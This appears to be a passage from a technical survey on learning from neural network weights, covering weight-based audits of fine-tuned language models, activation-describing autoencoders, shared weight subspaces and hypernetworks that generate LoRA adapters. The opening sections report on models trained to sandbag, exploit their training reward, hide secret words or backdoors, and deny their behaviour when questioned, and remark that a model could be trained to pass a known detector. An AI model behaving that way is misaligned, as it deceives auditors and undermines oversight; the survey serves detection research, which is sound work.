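- One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the scoring system used in its training. With the adapter, it admitted 16 of 52 habits, compared with two without it. It never stated the goal behind them.
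- Two models came from an earlier exercise in which ten methods had failed to detect sandbagging reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers described something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that did not sandbag.

If one model in a hundred sandbags, a single answer of this kind raises the probability that a given model sandbags from 1% to only about 2%. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false positives. The adapter tends to describe behaviours used in training even when a model has none of them, especially when it is the base model.

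Despite their name, these adapters probably don't read weights. They change the model's computation but never receive the weights as input, and the model then answers a question in the usual way. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their method mainly interprets weights or activations. Shenoy and colleagues found that on Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. One vector can hardly contain a procedure for reading billions of weights, so the model's activations must already contain the information.

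### Describing activations in words

Other recent methods interpret activations rather than weights. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions still contain false claims about the text the model was given, and further training does not make these less frequent.

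In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied these autoencoders to fine-tuning. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the autoencoder describe the difference. They tested this on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, each with 20 fine-tunes trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the fine-tunes.

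The most informative activations came before the user's message, in the fixed text that opens every conversation. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor can compare them without having to guess which question would reveal a change. This may not work for backdoors, since the fine-tuned model could process the opening text normally and change only when the trigger appears. The method detected emergent misalignment better than one that used only outputs, but not as well as the best existing methods for comparing models.

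A model could also be trained to read weights directly. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) cites *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), a paper on reading network weights with language models, as part of recent work that trains models to read activations or weights. Kundu instead gave weights to a general-purpose model with no such training and asked it which of two models was sycophantic. A later section covers this test.

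### The case for auditing by weights

The case for this kind of audit is that a network's weights and architecture determine its response to every possible input, so a backdoor must be somewhere in the weights even if nobody ever types the trigger. If the base model did not have the backdoor, it must depend on the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights.

An audit of the weights has to be combined with tests of the whole AI system in which the model is used. A model that can search the web or run programs may do something harmful only after reading a particular page, or after many steps that each look harmless. The weights still determine how the model responds to that page, but an auditor can't learn from them which pages the model will find or what its tools will let it do.

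An auditor may also lack the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition directly to the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. The methods described earlier for tracing a model's ancestry, or for reconstructing a base model from several of its LoRA fine-tunes, could sometimes help. But an auditor who has both sets of weights and studies only the difference will still miss a problem that was already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two hidden behaviours. Their adapter described the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in the base model.

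The argument also requires that someone can extract the relevant information from the weights, and the evidence that this is possible is mixed. The hash example shows that a file can completely determine a behaviour without making it practical to find the input that causes it. A model's response to a trigger seems easier to recover than the trigger itself. Knowing the response is still useful, since a company that learns its model has a hidden habit of helping with harmful requests can reject the model without knowing the trigger. However, methods that read only the weights have so far mostly produced labels. Of the methods with measured results on language models, all those that described a hidden behaviour in words ran the model, and WeightWatch needed either a triggered input or a large set of conversations.

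Finally, a method that finds planted behaviours must also find natural ones. Most of the test models had one distinct behaviour, often added with a small LoRA update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many behaviours at once, and some changes may be too subtle for anyone to have thought of planting them. Success on planted cases can be narrow, as when Goel and colleagues' adapters failed to transfer from topics to news. Researchers plant behaviours so that they know the right answer, and training on more varied ones helps. On Qwen3-14B, going from one category of training behaviour to seven raised the rate of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% on unseen behaviours of similar kinds. On AuditBench, the rate rose only from 1.9% to about 10%, and it stopped improving after five categories.

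Qwen's tendency to use emoji is better evidence of transfer, because nobody planted it for the test and the team confirmed it by running the model. But the habit is harmless, and nobody had tried to hide it. A developer who knew which detector an auditor would use could train a model to pass it. Introspection adapters exposed many of the AuditBench models, even though these had learned not to admit their behaviour when questioned. However, nobody had trained those models against the adapters.

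## Do trained models share a small region of weight space?

A network with random weights almost never works, so generating new networks requires knowing where in weight space the good ones are. Much of the research on weight generation assumes that trained networks occupy a structured region with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. If so, a generator could learn a few thousand coordinates instead of millions or billions of weights.

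Researchers have supported this hypothesis with evidence for three different claims:

- A network can learn a task while its weights move in only a few randomly chosen directions.
- Models fine-tuned from one base model differ from each other mainly along a few shared directions.
- Networks trained independently, from different starting weights, also share a few directions.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Each task might need only a few directions, but different tasks might need different ones. Fine-tuned models might share directions only because they inherited them from their base model.

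### Learning in a random subspace

Suppose we want the four-weight network to return 4 for x = 2 and 6 for x = −2. If w1 is positive and w2 negative, the weights have to meet two conditions, v1·w1 = 2 and v2·w2 = −3. The solutions form a two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional weight space. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define the intrinsic dimension of a problem as

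intrinsic dimension = number of weights − dimension of the set of solutions

which is 4 − 2 = 2 here. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) develops this difference, known as the co-dimension of the solution set, into a more general definition.

Nobody can count the conditions for a real network this way, so Li and colleagues estimated the number by restricting training. They wrote the D weights of a network as

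θ = θ₀ + P·z

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only z, so the weights can move in only d directions. The team then raised d until training succeeded. For the small network, a random line (d = 1) would almost certainly miss the surface of solutions, while a random plane (d = 2) can meet it.

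A network counted as successful if it reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, because matching the full performance of a well-tuned network could require almost as many dimensions as there are weights. For a network with 199,210 weights trained on MNIST, about 750 dimensions were enough, or 0.4% of the total. A convolutional network with 44,426 weights needed about 290. Across 20 MNIST networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the number of dimensions needed, called the intrinsic dimension, varied by a factor of only 1.33.

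However, a low intrinsic dimension means that the set of solutions is very large. By the formula above, the adequate solutions for the first MNIST network form a set with about 198,460 dimensions. The set is still thin, because a random point has to meet 750 conditions to be in it. The directions in P were also random, and a different P would lead to a different solution. These experiments therefore show that good weights are plentiful, which is almost the opposite of showing that they all lie in one small region.

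### How principal component analysis finds a shared subspace

Researchers usually check whether several models share directions by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to their weights. PCA subtracts the average weight vector from each model, then finds the direction along which the results vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few of these directions, called principal components, span a subspace in which each model's position is a short list of coefficients.

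Here are three models with three weights each, whose average is (4, 5, 2):

| Model | Weights | Minus the average | Rebuilt from one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 9, 3) | (3, 4, 1) | (7, 9, 2) |
| B | (4, 5, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | (4, 5, 2) |
| C | (1, 1, 3) | (−3, −4, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |

The first component is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the models' coefficients along it are 5, 0 and −5. The second is (0, 0, 1), with coefficients of 1, −2 and 1. The squared coefficients add up to 50 for the first component and 6 for the second, so the first explains 50/56 of the variance, or about 89%. The last column shows each model rebuilt from the average and the first component alone. All three rebuilt models have the same third weight. If that weight controlled an important behaviour, the rebuilt models would no longer differ in that behaviour, even though we kept 89% of the variance.

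Two components rebuild these three models exactly, and would even if each model had a billion weights, because three points always lie in a plane. In general, n models need at most n − 1 components, because their differences from the average add up to zero, so the last difference follows from the others. PCA can therefore fit 500 lists of random numbers exactly with 499 components.

A perfect fit to the original models is therefore not evidence of shared structure. A more informative result is that a few components explain much more of the variance than they would for random vectors. With 500 long random vectors, each component would explain only about 0.2%. A better test is to rebuild a model that was not used in the PCA and check whether it still works.

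### A collection of personalised image models

The clearest case of a shared subspace comes from fine-tunes of one image generator. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2024) created about 65,000 versions of a Stable Diffusion model, each trained to draw one particular person. The people were synthetic, each based on a celebrity photograph with labels such as "male" or "young". Each version was a rank-1 LoRA adapter, flattened into a vector of 100,000 numbers.

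They used PCA to reduce these vectors to 1,000 coefficients, far fewer than the roughly 65,000 that the number of models would allow. They call the resulting space weights2weights. To find a direction for an attribute, they trained a linear classifier to separate the models with the attribute from those without it. The direction n at right angles to the classifier's boundary gives an edit:

θ_edited = θ + α·n

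The edited model draws the changed person in every new image. Dravid and colleagues compared this with adding words to the prompt and with Concept Sliders, which trains an adapter for each attribute. The table gives the similarity between the faces before and after each edit, where a higher score means that the person is easier to recognise:

| Edit | Prompt | Concept Sliders | weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|
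| Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Chubbiness | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

An edit that did nothing would score well here, so the team also measured how well the new images matched a description of the edit. On this measure, weights2weights scored highest for gender and narrow eyes, and about the same as Concept Sliders for chubbiness.

The subspace also helped to model new people from a single photograph. For each of 100 people, Dravid and colleagues trained only the coefficients, which kept the model inside the subspace. The generated faces had a similarity of 0.64 to the real person, compared with 0.43 for ordinary LoRA training on the same photograph, which overfitted, and 0.69 for LoRA training on several images. The team could also draw random coefficients to get models of people who were not in the collection, although these people resembled their nearest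 neighbours in features such as the jawline.

The edits and likenesses both improved as the collection grew. But directions for attributes that often occur together, such as gender and facial hair, remained partly mixed, and the subspace did poorly on people with unusual features.

This is good evidence that closely related fine-tunes share directions, but the collection is unusually uniform, with one base model, one training method and one type of subject. Rank-1 adapters also avoid most of the ambiguity in how LoRA stores an update, because the matrix R that can be inserted between B and A is a single number.

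Some researchers create this uniformity on purpose. In *Weight Space Representation Learning via Neural Field Adaptation* (2025), Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk store each image or shape as a low-rank adapter to one pretrained neural field. All the adapters start from the same weights, and some entries stay fixed at zero to remove symmetries. Each adapter multiplies the base weights instead of adding to them. The resulting weights were more consistent across different starting points than those of separate small networks, and diffusion models trained on them generated better shapes and images. So the structure in a collection of weights can come from how researchers made the collection rather than from a general property of good solutions.

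### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that networks with the same architecture converge to a shared subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights, training data and task. The paper analyses more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 Vision Transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B.

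For the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions per layer accounted for most of the variation. Five Vision Transformers that had not been used to find the subspace averaged 87.8% accuracy when rebuilt using 16 dimensions, with their first and last layers unchanged, compared with 91.3% for the original models. Rebuilding models from the original collection reduced accuracy only from 94.4% to 94.1%.

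Most of these models are, or may be, fine-tunes. The best test of independently trained networks used nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, trained from random starting weights on datasets as different as faces, house numbers and medical scans. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of the nine without further training, each time using a subspace found from the other eight. The original networks averaged 81.0% accuracy.

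| Variance kept | Accuracy, model included in PCA | Accuracy, model left out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| 70% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

Leaving a model out made little difference once the subspace kept 80% of the variance, so these networks do share some structure. But Kaushik and colleagues applied PCA to small pieces of each layer rather than to whole networks, and having patterns in common among those pieces is a much weaker property than lying in a small region of weight space. For the ResNets, each piece was one filter connecting one input channel to one output channel. A 3 by 3 filter has nine numbers, so its subspace can have at most nine dimensions, and the method cannot compress ResNet-50's many 1 by 1 filters, which are single numbers.

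The networks therefore share a few filter patterns, perhaps blurs and edges, but each network needs its own coefficients for how much of each pattern goes into each filter. Capturing 80% of the variance took about 2.1 million coefficients per network, and a generator given the shared patterns would still have to produce all of them.

For the language-model adapters, the pieces were the rows of A and the columns of B. With 500 adapters of rank 16, this gives 8,000 vectors per layer for each of the two matrices, so the length of the vectors, rather than the number of models, now limits the number of components.

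### Shared ancestry and alignment

Kaushik and colleagues took their 500 Vision Transformers from Hugging Face without filtering them, and describe the models' starting weights as varied. But nearly all the documented vision models in Horwitz and colleagues' atlas were one step from a base model, so many of the 500 are probably fine-tunes of a few popular models, and the five unseen models may have the same ancestors. If so, the good results on those five are evidence that related models share a subspace, but little evidence that independently trained networks do.

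Permutation symmetry is another reason to suspect that the 500 models share an ancestor. If we reordered the numbers in one model's residual stream, along with all the weights that read or write them, the model would work exactly as before, but its weights would no longer fit the 16-dimensional subspace. No such subspace of the raw weights can therefore contain every good network of an architecture. Fine-tunes of one model usually keep its order, but there is no reason to expect independently trained transformers to have the same order.

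The ResNet experiment avoids this problem because the top left corner of a filter plays the same role in every network. But it does so only by ignoring which units the filter connects, and those connections account for much of the difference between networks.

LoRA adapters raise a related difficulty. Many different pairs of matrices B and A can store the same update, so the analysis by Kaushik and colleagues describes the stored matrices, not the update itself. Replacing B and A with BR and R⁻¹A, where R is any invertible matrix, doesn't change which directions an adapter uses, but it can change how much variance each one appears to have. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest analysing the product BA instead. Shared starting values could also create overlap, because LoRA normally starts A at random values, and if many adapters began with the same ones, their A matrices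 would share directions before training.

### Baselines and preserved function

The black line in Kaushik and colleagues' plots shows how the variance would be spread if every model used its own directions. Real models are far from this line, but any group of models with a common ancestor would be too. The team also rebuilt adapters from the components they had left out, and these adapters did much worse. This is expected, because PCA keeps the components that capture the most variation. A more revealing test would compare the subspace with another of the same dimension, chosen without looking at trained networks. For the ResNet filters, a standard set of smooth patterns could define the comparison subspace.

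Comparing shared directions with random ones is especially important for learning new tasks. Kaushik and colleagues froze a shared subspace for Vision Transformers and trained only about 10,000 coefficients, compared with 86 million weights in full training. Accuracy was 90.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% for full training, and 90.1% on a set of flower photographs, compared with 98.8%. These are useful results for so few coefficients. On all five tasks they tried, they reached at least 90% of full-training performance, but Li and colleagues reached that 90% level on MNIST with random directions. To show that the shared directions are special, Kaushik and colleagues would need to show that they beat random ones with the same number of coefficients.

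The share of variance kept also doesn't reliably predict whether a network still works. In the ResNet table, keeping 60% of the variance lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points for models left out of the PCA, while keeping 95% instead of 90% hardly changed it. Another experiment used 20 small networks, each trained to generate one 3D shape. Rebuilding them with 95% of the variance raised their average distance from the true shape from 0.051 to 0.087, though the results varied widely. For the 18 StyleGAN2 image generators that the team could evaluate, the overall quality score hardly changed on average, but the rebuilt networks' images differed from the originals by roughly a tenth of the full brightness range.

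Kaushik and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, analysing more tasks gives a better estimate of the main shared subspace. They note that this doesn't prove such a subspace captures most of the variation. A second theorem shows that independently trained networks would end up with similar subspaces if training made each layer's main weight directions match the main directions in its inputs. It is not yet known whether ordinary networks do this.

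### The case for weights as a standard kind of data

In their position paper, Wang and colleagues argue that generative AI should treat weights as a standard type of data, alongside images, sound and text. Developers currently train or fine-tune a model again for each new task or user. Statisticians who have many examples with a common structure would instead model that structure and sample from it. Wang and colleagues propose doing this for weights by learning the distribution

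p(W | A, C, R)

Here W is a set of weights or a weight update, A is the architecture, C describes the task or user, and R covers the training method and the quality of the result. Someone who wanted a model for a new task would describe the task and sample W.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons to expect that a generator can learn the distribution of trained weights. Low-loss paths connect many trained networks, and symmetries account for much of the apparent variety among them. Many changes to a trained network's weights barely affect its performance. Training also favours some solutions over others, such as those with small or low-rank weights, which gives a generator patterns to learn. Networks often contain reusable parts, and they may share subspaces. Wang and colleagues call the evidence for universal subspaces "still preliminary" and note that researchers dispute whether training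 stays within a single small subspace. They also point out that a path between two good networks doesn't give a generator a way to find new networks that are robust or safe.

One objection they discuss is that weight generation will not matter until it can replace the training of complete foundation models. They reply that it could first replace the many small updates that developers now make by fine-tuning. Another objection is that weight generation is just model merging under a new name. They answer that merging combines a few compatible models, while a generator learns from a large collection and produces weights for a new request. They also warn that a generator could reproduce backdoors or proprietary weights from its training data, and call for model zoos that record each model's origin, licence and training.

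This argument depends more on the disputed evidence for some kinds of weight generation than for others. Adapter generation, which Wang and colleagues consider the most mature use, requires only that fine-tunes of one base model have a common structure, and the personalised image models are good evidence that they do. Generating weights for an unfamiliar architecture is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues suggest that universal subspaces might provide coordinates that work across architectures, but each subspace found by Kaushik and colleagues is specific to one architecture, and they know of no method for comparing subspaces across architectures.

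## Networks that output weights for a described task

In the collection of personalised image models, researchers made a new model by choosing its coefficients. A hypernetwork replaces this choice with a computation:

h(c) = θ

Here c describes a task, and θ is the set of weights for a network that should perform it. The description can be a sentence, a document, a batch of example questions or a diagram of an architecture. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork's own weights φ, to minimise

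average over tasks c and examples (x, y) of L(f(x; h(c)), y)

where f is the generated network and L is its error. The generated network has the same architecture as one trained in the ordinary way and runs in the same way. As *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) explains, the difference is that its weights come from another network instead of directly from the data.

### Training through the generated network

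Suppose each task is to multiply positive numbers by c. In the four-weight network, we fix w1 = 1, w2 = −1 and v2 = 3, and let the hypernetwork generate v1 = φ·c, starting with φ = 0.5. For c = 2, the generated weight is 1, so for x = 2 the network returns 2 instead of 4. The squared error is 4, and its slope with respect to v1 is −8. Since v1 rises by 2 per unit of φ, the slope with respect to φ is −8·2 = −16. A gradient-descent step with step size 0.01 therefore raises φ to 0.66.

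The gradient passes through the generated network to the hypernetwork, and no training step changes v1 directly. This step also improves the weight for c = 3, from 1.5 to 1.98, although it did not use that task. If training continues until φ = 1, the hypernetwork outputs the right weight for every c.

The alternative is to train the hypernetwork to reproduce stored weights, by minimising the difference between h(c) and the weights of a network already trained for task c. This requires no forward pass through the generated network and can use published adapters. However, it penalises the hypernetwork for outputting different weights that work equally well. If half the stored networks for a task are the four-weight network and half are its swapped copy, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which, as we saw earlier, returns 0 for every input. Training through the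 generated network avoids this problem because either copy performs the task.

### From one network to unseen architectures

*Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces hypernetworks to Schmidhuber's 1992 work on a slow network that learned to produce weight changes for a fast one. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the modern term and used hypernetworks to vary the weights within a single network. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, normally uses the same weights at every step of a sequence. When a hypernetwork generated weights that could differ between steps, the LSTM came close to the best results of the time in language modelling, handwriting generation and translation.

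*Starting Positions Matter* (2025) notes that these early hypernetworks had to be retrained for each new network. A graph hypernetwork avoids this by taking the architecture as its input c. Each node in the graph is an operation, such as a convolution with a certain filter size, and the edges show how data flows between operations. Unlike the graph metanetworks described earlier, which take a network's existing weights as input, a graph hypernetwork starts with an architecture that has no weights and generates them.

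Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, trained a graph hypernetwork on architectures from DeepNets-1M, a collection of a million designs. At each training step, as described in *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* (2023), the hypernetwork predicts weights for several architectures, the resulting networks classify a small batch of images, and their errors are used to update the hypernetwork. Once trained, it produces weights for a new architecture in a fraction of a second, even on an ordinary processor. Knyazev and colleagues call the performance "surprisingly good". But each graph hypernetwork learns from one dataset, so it covers many architectures but only one task. *Starting Positions Matter* treats the predicted weights as an initialisation for further training.

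### Why adapters are easier to generate

Recent hypernetworks for language models mostly generate weights for many tasks on one base model. They generate LoRA adapters because complete weight matrices are too large. Most of a hypernetwork's weights are in its output layer, which grows in proportion to the number of weights it produces.

A query matrix in the language model Mistral-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If the hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 512 units, generating this matrix directly takes 512 × 16.8 million connections, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than the total number of weights in Mistral-7B. A rank-8 adapter for the same matrix has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so generating it takes about 34 million connections.

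Adapters also tolerate errors better than complete networks do. An adapter that contains only zeros leaves the base model working as before, so a hypernetwork can start with small changes and improve them. A complete network does nothing useful until its weights are roughly right in every layer.

### Text-to-LoRA

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates an adapter from a short description of a task. A text encoder turns the description into a vector. A hypernetwork combines this vector with learned codes for a layer and a type of matrix, and outputs the adapter for that matrix. It handles all the layers as one batch, so a single forward pass gives the complete adapter. For Mistral-7B, the adapter changes the query and value matrices and has 3.4 million weights. The hypernetwork comes in three sizes. The largest has 55 million weights, and the smallest, which outputs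 one row or column of an adapter matrix at a time, has 5 million.

The team trained the hypernetworks through the language model on 479 text tasks, each with 128 descriptions, then tested them on descriptions of ten benchmarks that were not among the training tasks. The table shows some of the results for the largest hypernetwork. The "shared adapter" is one ordinary LoRA adapter trained on all the training tasks, and the "own adapter" is trained on the benchmark's own data.

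| Benchmark | Base model | Shared adapter | Text-to-LoRA | Own adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 54.2% | 68.0% | 75.5% | 85.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 49.7% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 92.6% |
| PIQA (everyday problems) | 72.8% | 81.8% | 82.1% | 69.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 40.9% | 47.5% | 45.8% | 53.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 43.1% | 48.1% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
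| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2% | 39.6% | 39.2% | – |
| Average of all ten | 55.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% | – |

Text-to-LoRA did much better than prompting. Adding the task description to the prompt raised the base model's average to 60.6%, and adding three worked examples raised it to 61.0%. But most of the gain didn't require a hypernetwork. The shared adapter, which is the same for every task, came within 1.4 points of Text-to-LoRA.

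Averaged over the eight benchmarks the paper uses to compare them, Text-to-LoRA scored 73.9% and adapters trained on each benchmark scored 75.8%. This small gap is misleading because Text-to-LoRA was 26 points behind on HellaSwag but made up much of the difference on PIQA, where the benchmark's own adapter had overfitted and did worse than the base model.

Charakorn and colleagues also trained versions of their hypernetwork to reproduce stored adapters. With about ten hours of training each, these versions averaged 61.8% on the benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for versions trained through the language model. Averaging the adapters for the training tasks gave 60.9%. The team found that adapters for similar tasks were not close together in weight space, so the hypernetwork had no smooth pattern to learn. The swapped networks above show how a hypernetwork without such a pattern can produce something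 close to an average.

### Drag-and-Drop LLMs

In *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) train a hypernetwork to reproduce stored adapters and report good results on new datasets. The hypernetwork's input is a batch of 32 to 128 questions from the new dataset, without answers. A text encoder converts the questions into vectors, and a convolutional network expands these into adapters for every layer. During training, the team pairs each stored adapter with many random batches of questions from that adapter's training data.

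In the main experiment, the hypernetwork was trained on adapters of Qwen2.5-0.5B for six common-sense datasets and tested on a seventh, with each of the seven held out in turn. The generated adapters were on average 21 percentage points more accurate than the training adapters, but the training adapters were made for other datasets and did very badly on the new one. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, the training adapters averaged 13.5% and the generated adapter got 44.9%, while guessing would get about 50%. The generated adapters scored about the same as guessing on WinoGrande (50.0% with two options) and HellaSwag (25.9% with four).

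Comparisons with the unmodified base model are more informative. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 51.6%. On GSM8K, a larger Qwen model improved only from 64.4% to 66.3%. The biggest reported gain was on HumanEval, from 32.3% to 64.1%, but the generated adapter had ten attempts per problem. With one attempt, it scored 32.7%. The comparison omits how many attempts the base model had, so the real improvement may be close to zero.

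The method generates an adapter in seconds. Ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge for about 75 steps took 2,500 times as long and reached only 40.7% accuracy. After 300 steps, it was slightly more accurate than the generated adapter but took 12,000 times as long. These ratios apparently leave out the time spent training the hypernetwork and the adapters it learned from, so they matter mainly to someone who needs adapters for many datasets.

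### Doc-to-LoRA

A document can also serve as the task description, when the task is to answer questions about it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train a hypernetwork so that a model with the generated adapter, but without the document, answers like the original model with the document in its prompt. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, the training loss is

KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + h(c)) )

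where θ is the frozen base model and KL is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. This is a form of distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student.

The base model reads the document, and the hypernetwork converts the base model's activations into a rank-8 adapter for one matrix in each layer. If the document is very long, the hypernetwork processes it in chunks and stacks the adapters, which is the same as adding their updates. The hypernetwork has 309 million weights, and the main experiments use Gemma-2-2B as the base model. The training set contains about 3.2 million documents, mostly educational web pages, with questions written by another language model.

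The table compares Doc-to-LoRA with distilling each document separately by gradient descent. A score of 1 means the answers are as good as those of the base model with the document, or as much of it as fits, in its context window.

| Test set | Doc-to-LoRA | Distilled on generated questions | Distilled on the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short passages) | 0.866 | 0.650 | 0.988 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (long) | 0.857 | 0.745 | 0.901 |
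| MultiFieldQA (long) | 0.481 | 0.528 | 1.041 |
| QASPER (research papers) | 0.534 | 0.480 | 0.945 |

Doc-to-LoRA took about 0.2 seconds or less per document, while distillation on generated questions took between seven and eleven minutes. The last column is an upper limit, since nobody would normally know the question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA still loses about half the score on two of the long sets. The training documents had at most 2,344 tokens, while the long test documents had up to 32,000. In a simpler test, with one four-digit number hidden in a long text, a hypernetwork trained on texts of up to 256 tokens recovered the number almost perfectly from texts of 40,000 tokens.

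The main weakness appears when the document is unrelated to the question. When Charakorn and colleagues replaced the SQuAD passages with a book chapter, the score fell to 0.126, compared with 0.175 for the base model with the same chapter in its prompt. When the document was only the sentence "You are a useful assistant.", the score was 0.096, compared with 0.201 for the base model. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in training was. This is a problem for another use they propose, storing permanent instructions such as safety prompts in a model's weights, because the model would have to answer questions on every subject.

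Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) scaled up this approach in *Internalizer*, generating adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. Most of the hypernetwork is independent of the base model, so the team could train it on small models first. With an adapter for an unseen document, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without one. This test is easier than writing an answer unaided, because the model always receives the correct earlier tokens. The company that developed the system reported these figures.

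### Program-as-Weights

In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) use a hypernetwork as a compiler. A developer describes a function that is hard to write as ordinary code, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. A language model with 4 billion weights first rewrites the description and adds a few examples. A second model of the same size, trained as the hypernetwork, then produces an adapter for a frozen Qwen3-0.6B. The adapted model runs the function on the developer's computer.

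The adapter has rank 64, covers seven types of matrix in every layer and contains about 38.5 million numbers. For each type of matrix, training finds 64 versions of A and 64 versions of B that all functions share. The compiler outputs only the coefficients for mixing them, 7 × 2 × 64 = 896 per layer. More flexible designs, such as separate versions of A and B for each layer, gave lower accuracy.

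Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler through the frozen model on FuzzyBench, a set of 10 million examples written by GPT-5.2. The training data did not include the test functions. The team also used four existing datasets, two on spam (YouTube comments and SMS text messages) and two on opinions (Yelp and IMDB reviews). The SMS column gives F1, a score that combines missed spam with false alarms, and the other columns give accuracy.

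| Model | FuzzyBench | YouTube | SMS | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | 9.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with generated adapters | 73.8% | 90.4% | 80.8% | 95.8% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 49.6% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 68.7% | 93.6% | 89.0% | 98.1% | 94.6% |

On FuzzyBench, generating a separate adapter for each function worked much better than using one set of weights for all of them. With the same data and training budget, a single LoRA adapter reached at most 52.1%, and fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B reached 58.4%. The benefit was much larger than in *Text-to-LoRA*, perhaps because the functions are more varied and the compiler had far more training examples.

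Outside FuzzyBench, the small model no longer beats the large one. On all four existing datasets, it scored below the prompted 4-billion-weight model, which is the same size as the compiler. On 1,618 descriptions submitted by users, it scored 50.7%, just behind Qwen3-32B at 51.9%. Its remaining advantage is that it needs few resources. Compiling a function takes 2.3 seconds, each compressed adapter takes up 23 megabytes, and running the function needs about a fiftieth of the memory of Qwen3-32B.

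### Composing skills or retrieving adapters

A hypernetwork that does well on a new task may have combined skills from several training tasks, or it may have produced something close to the nearest adapter it was trained on. Hypernetworks can store adapters. When Charakorn and colleagues trained Text-to-LoRA to reproduce nine task-specific adapters, the copies averaged 73.4% on the nine corresponding benchmarks, almost exactly matching the originals. When the team gave it descriptions of the wrong tasks, the average fell to 51.4%, below the base model's 57.8%. We would expect this drop if each description retrieved the adapter for the task it named.

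The versions trained through the language model were tested on new tasks, but most of the benchmarks resembled the training tasks, and both included many multiple-choice questions. No training task involved writing code. On HumanEval, Text-to-LoRA scored 2 points higher than the base model and slightly lower than the shared adapter. Its gain over the base model on MBPP was larger, at 8.8 points, although the smallest hypernetwork scored below the base model. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that performance on fundamentally different tasks needs more study.

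The results of *Drag-and-Drop LLMs* do not rule out retrieval either. In the abstract, Liang and colleagues claim an improvement over the strongest training adapters, but their main results compare the generated adapters with the training adapters' average. A method that simply picked the best existing adapter would also beat that average. When they trained on four datasets and tested on three, the average gain was 11.4 points. With three training datasets it was 0.8, and with two it was −1.4. This drop could be due to a shortage of training datasets similar to the test datasets, or to a general shortage of examples.

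Documents provide better evidence that a hypernetwork can produce something new, because the facts in an unseen passage are often absent from every training document. Retrieving an old adapter would therefore rarely give the right answer. Charakorn and colleagues also gave Doc-to-LoRA the question instead of the passage, then showed the model only the passage. The answers contained 59% of the expected words in the right order, compared with 19% when the model had neither the passage nor an adapter. These answers were usually far too long, but the hypernetwork had never been trained to store questions.

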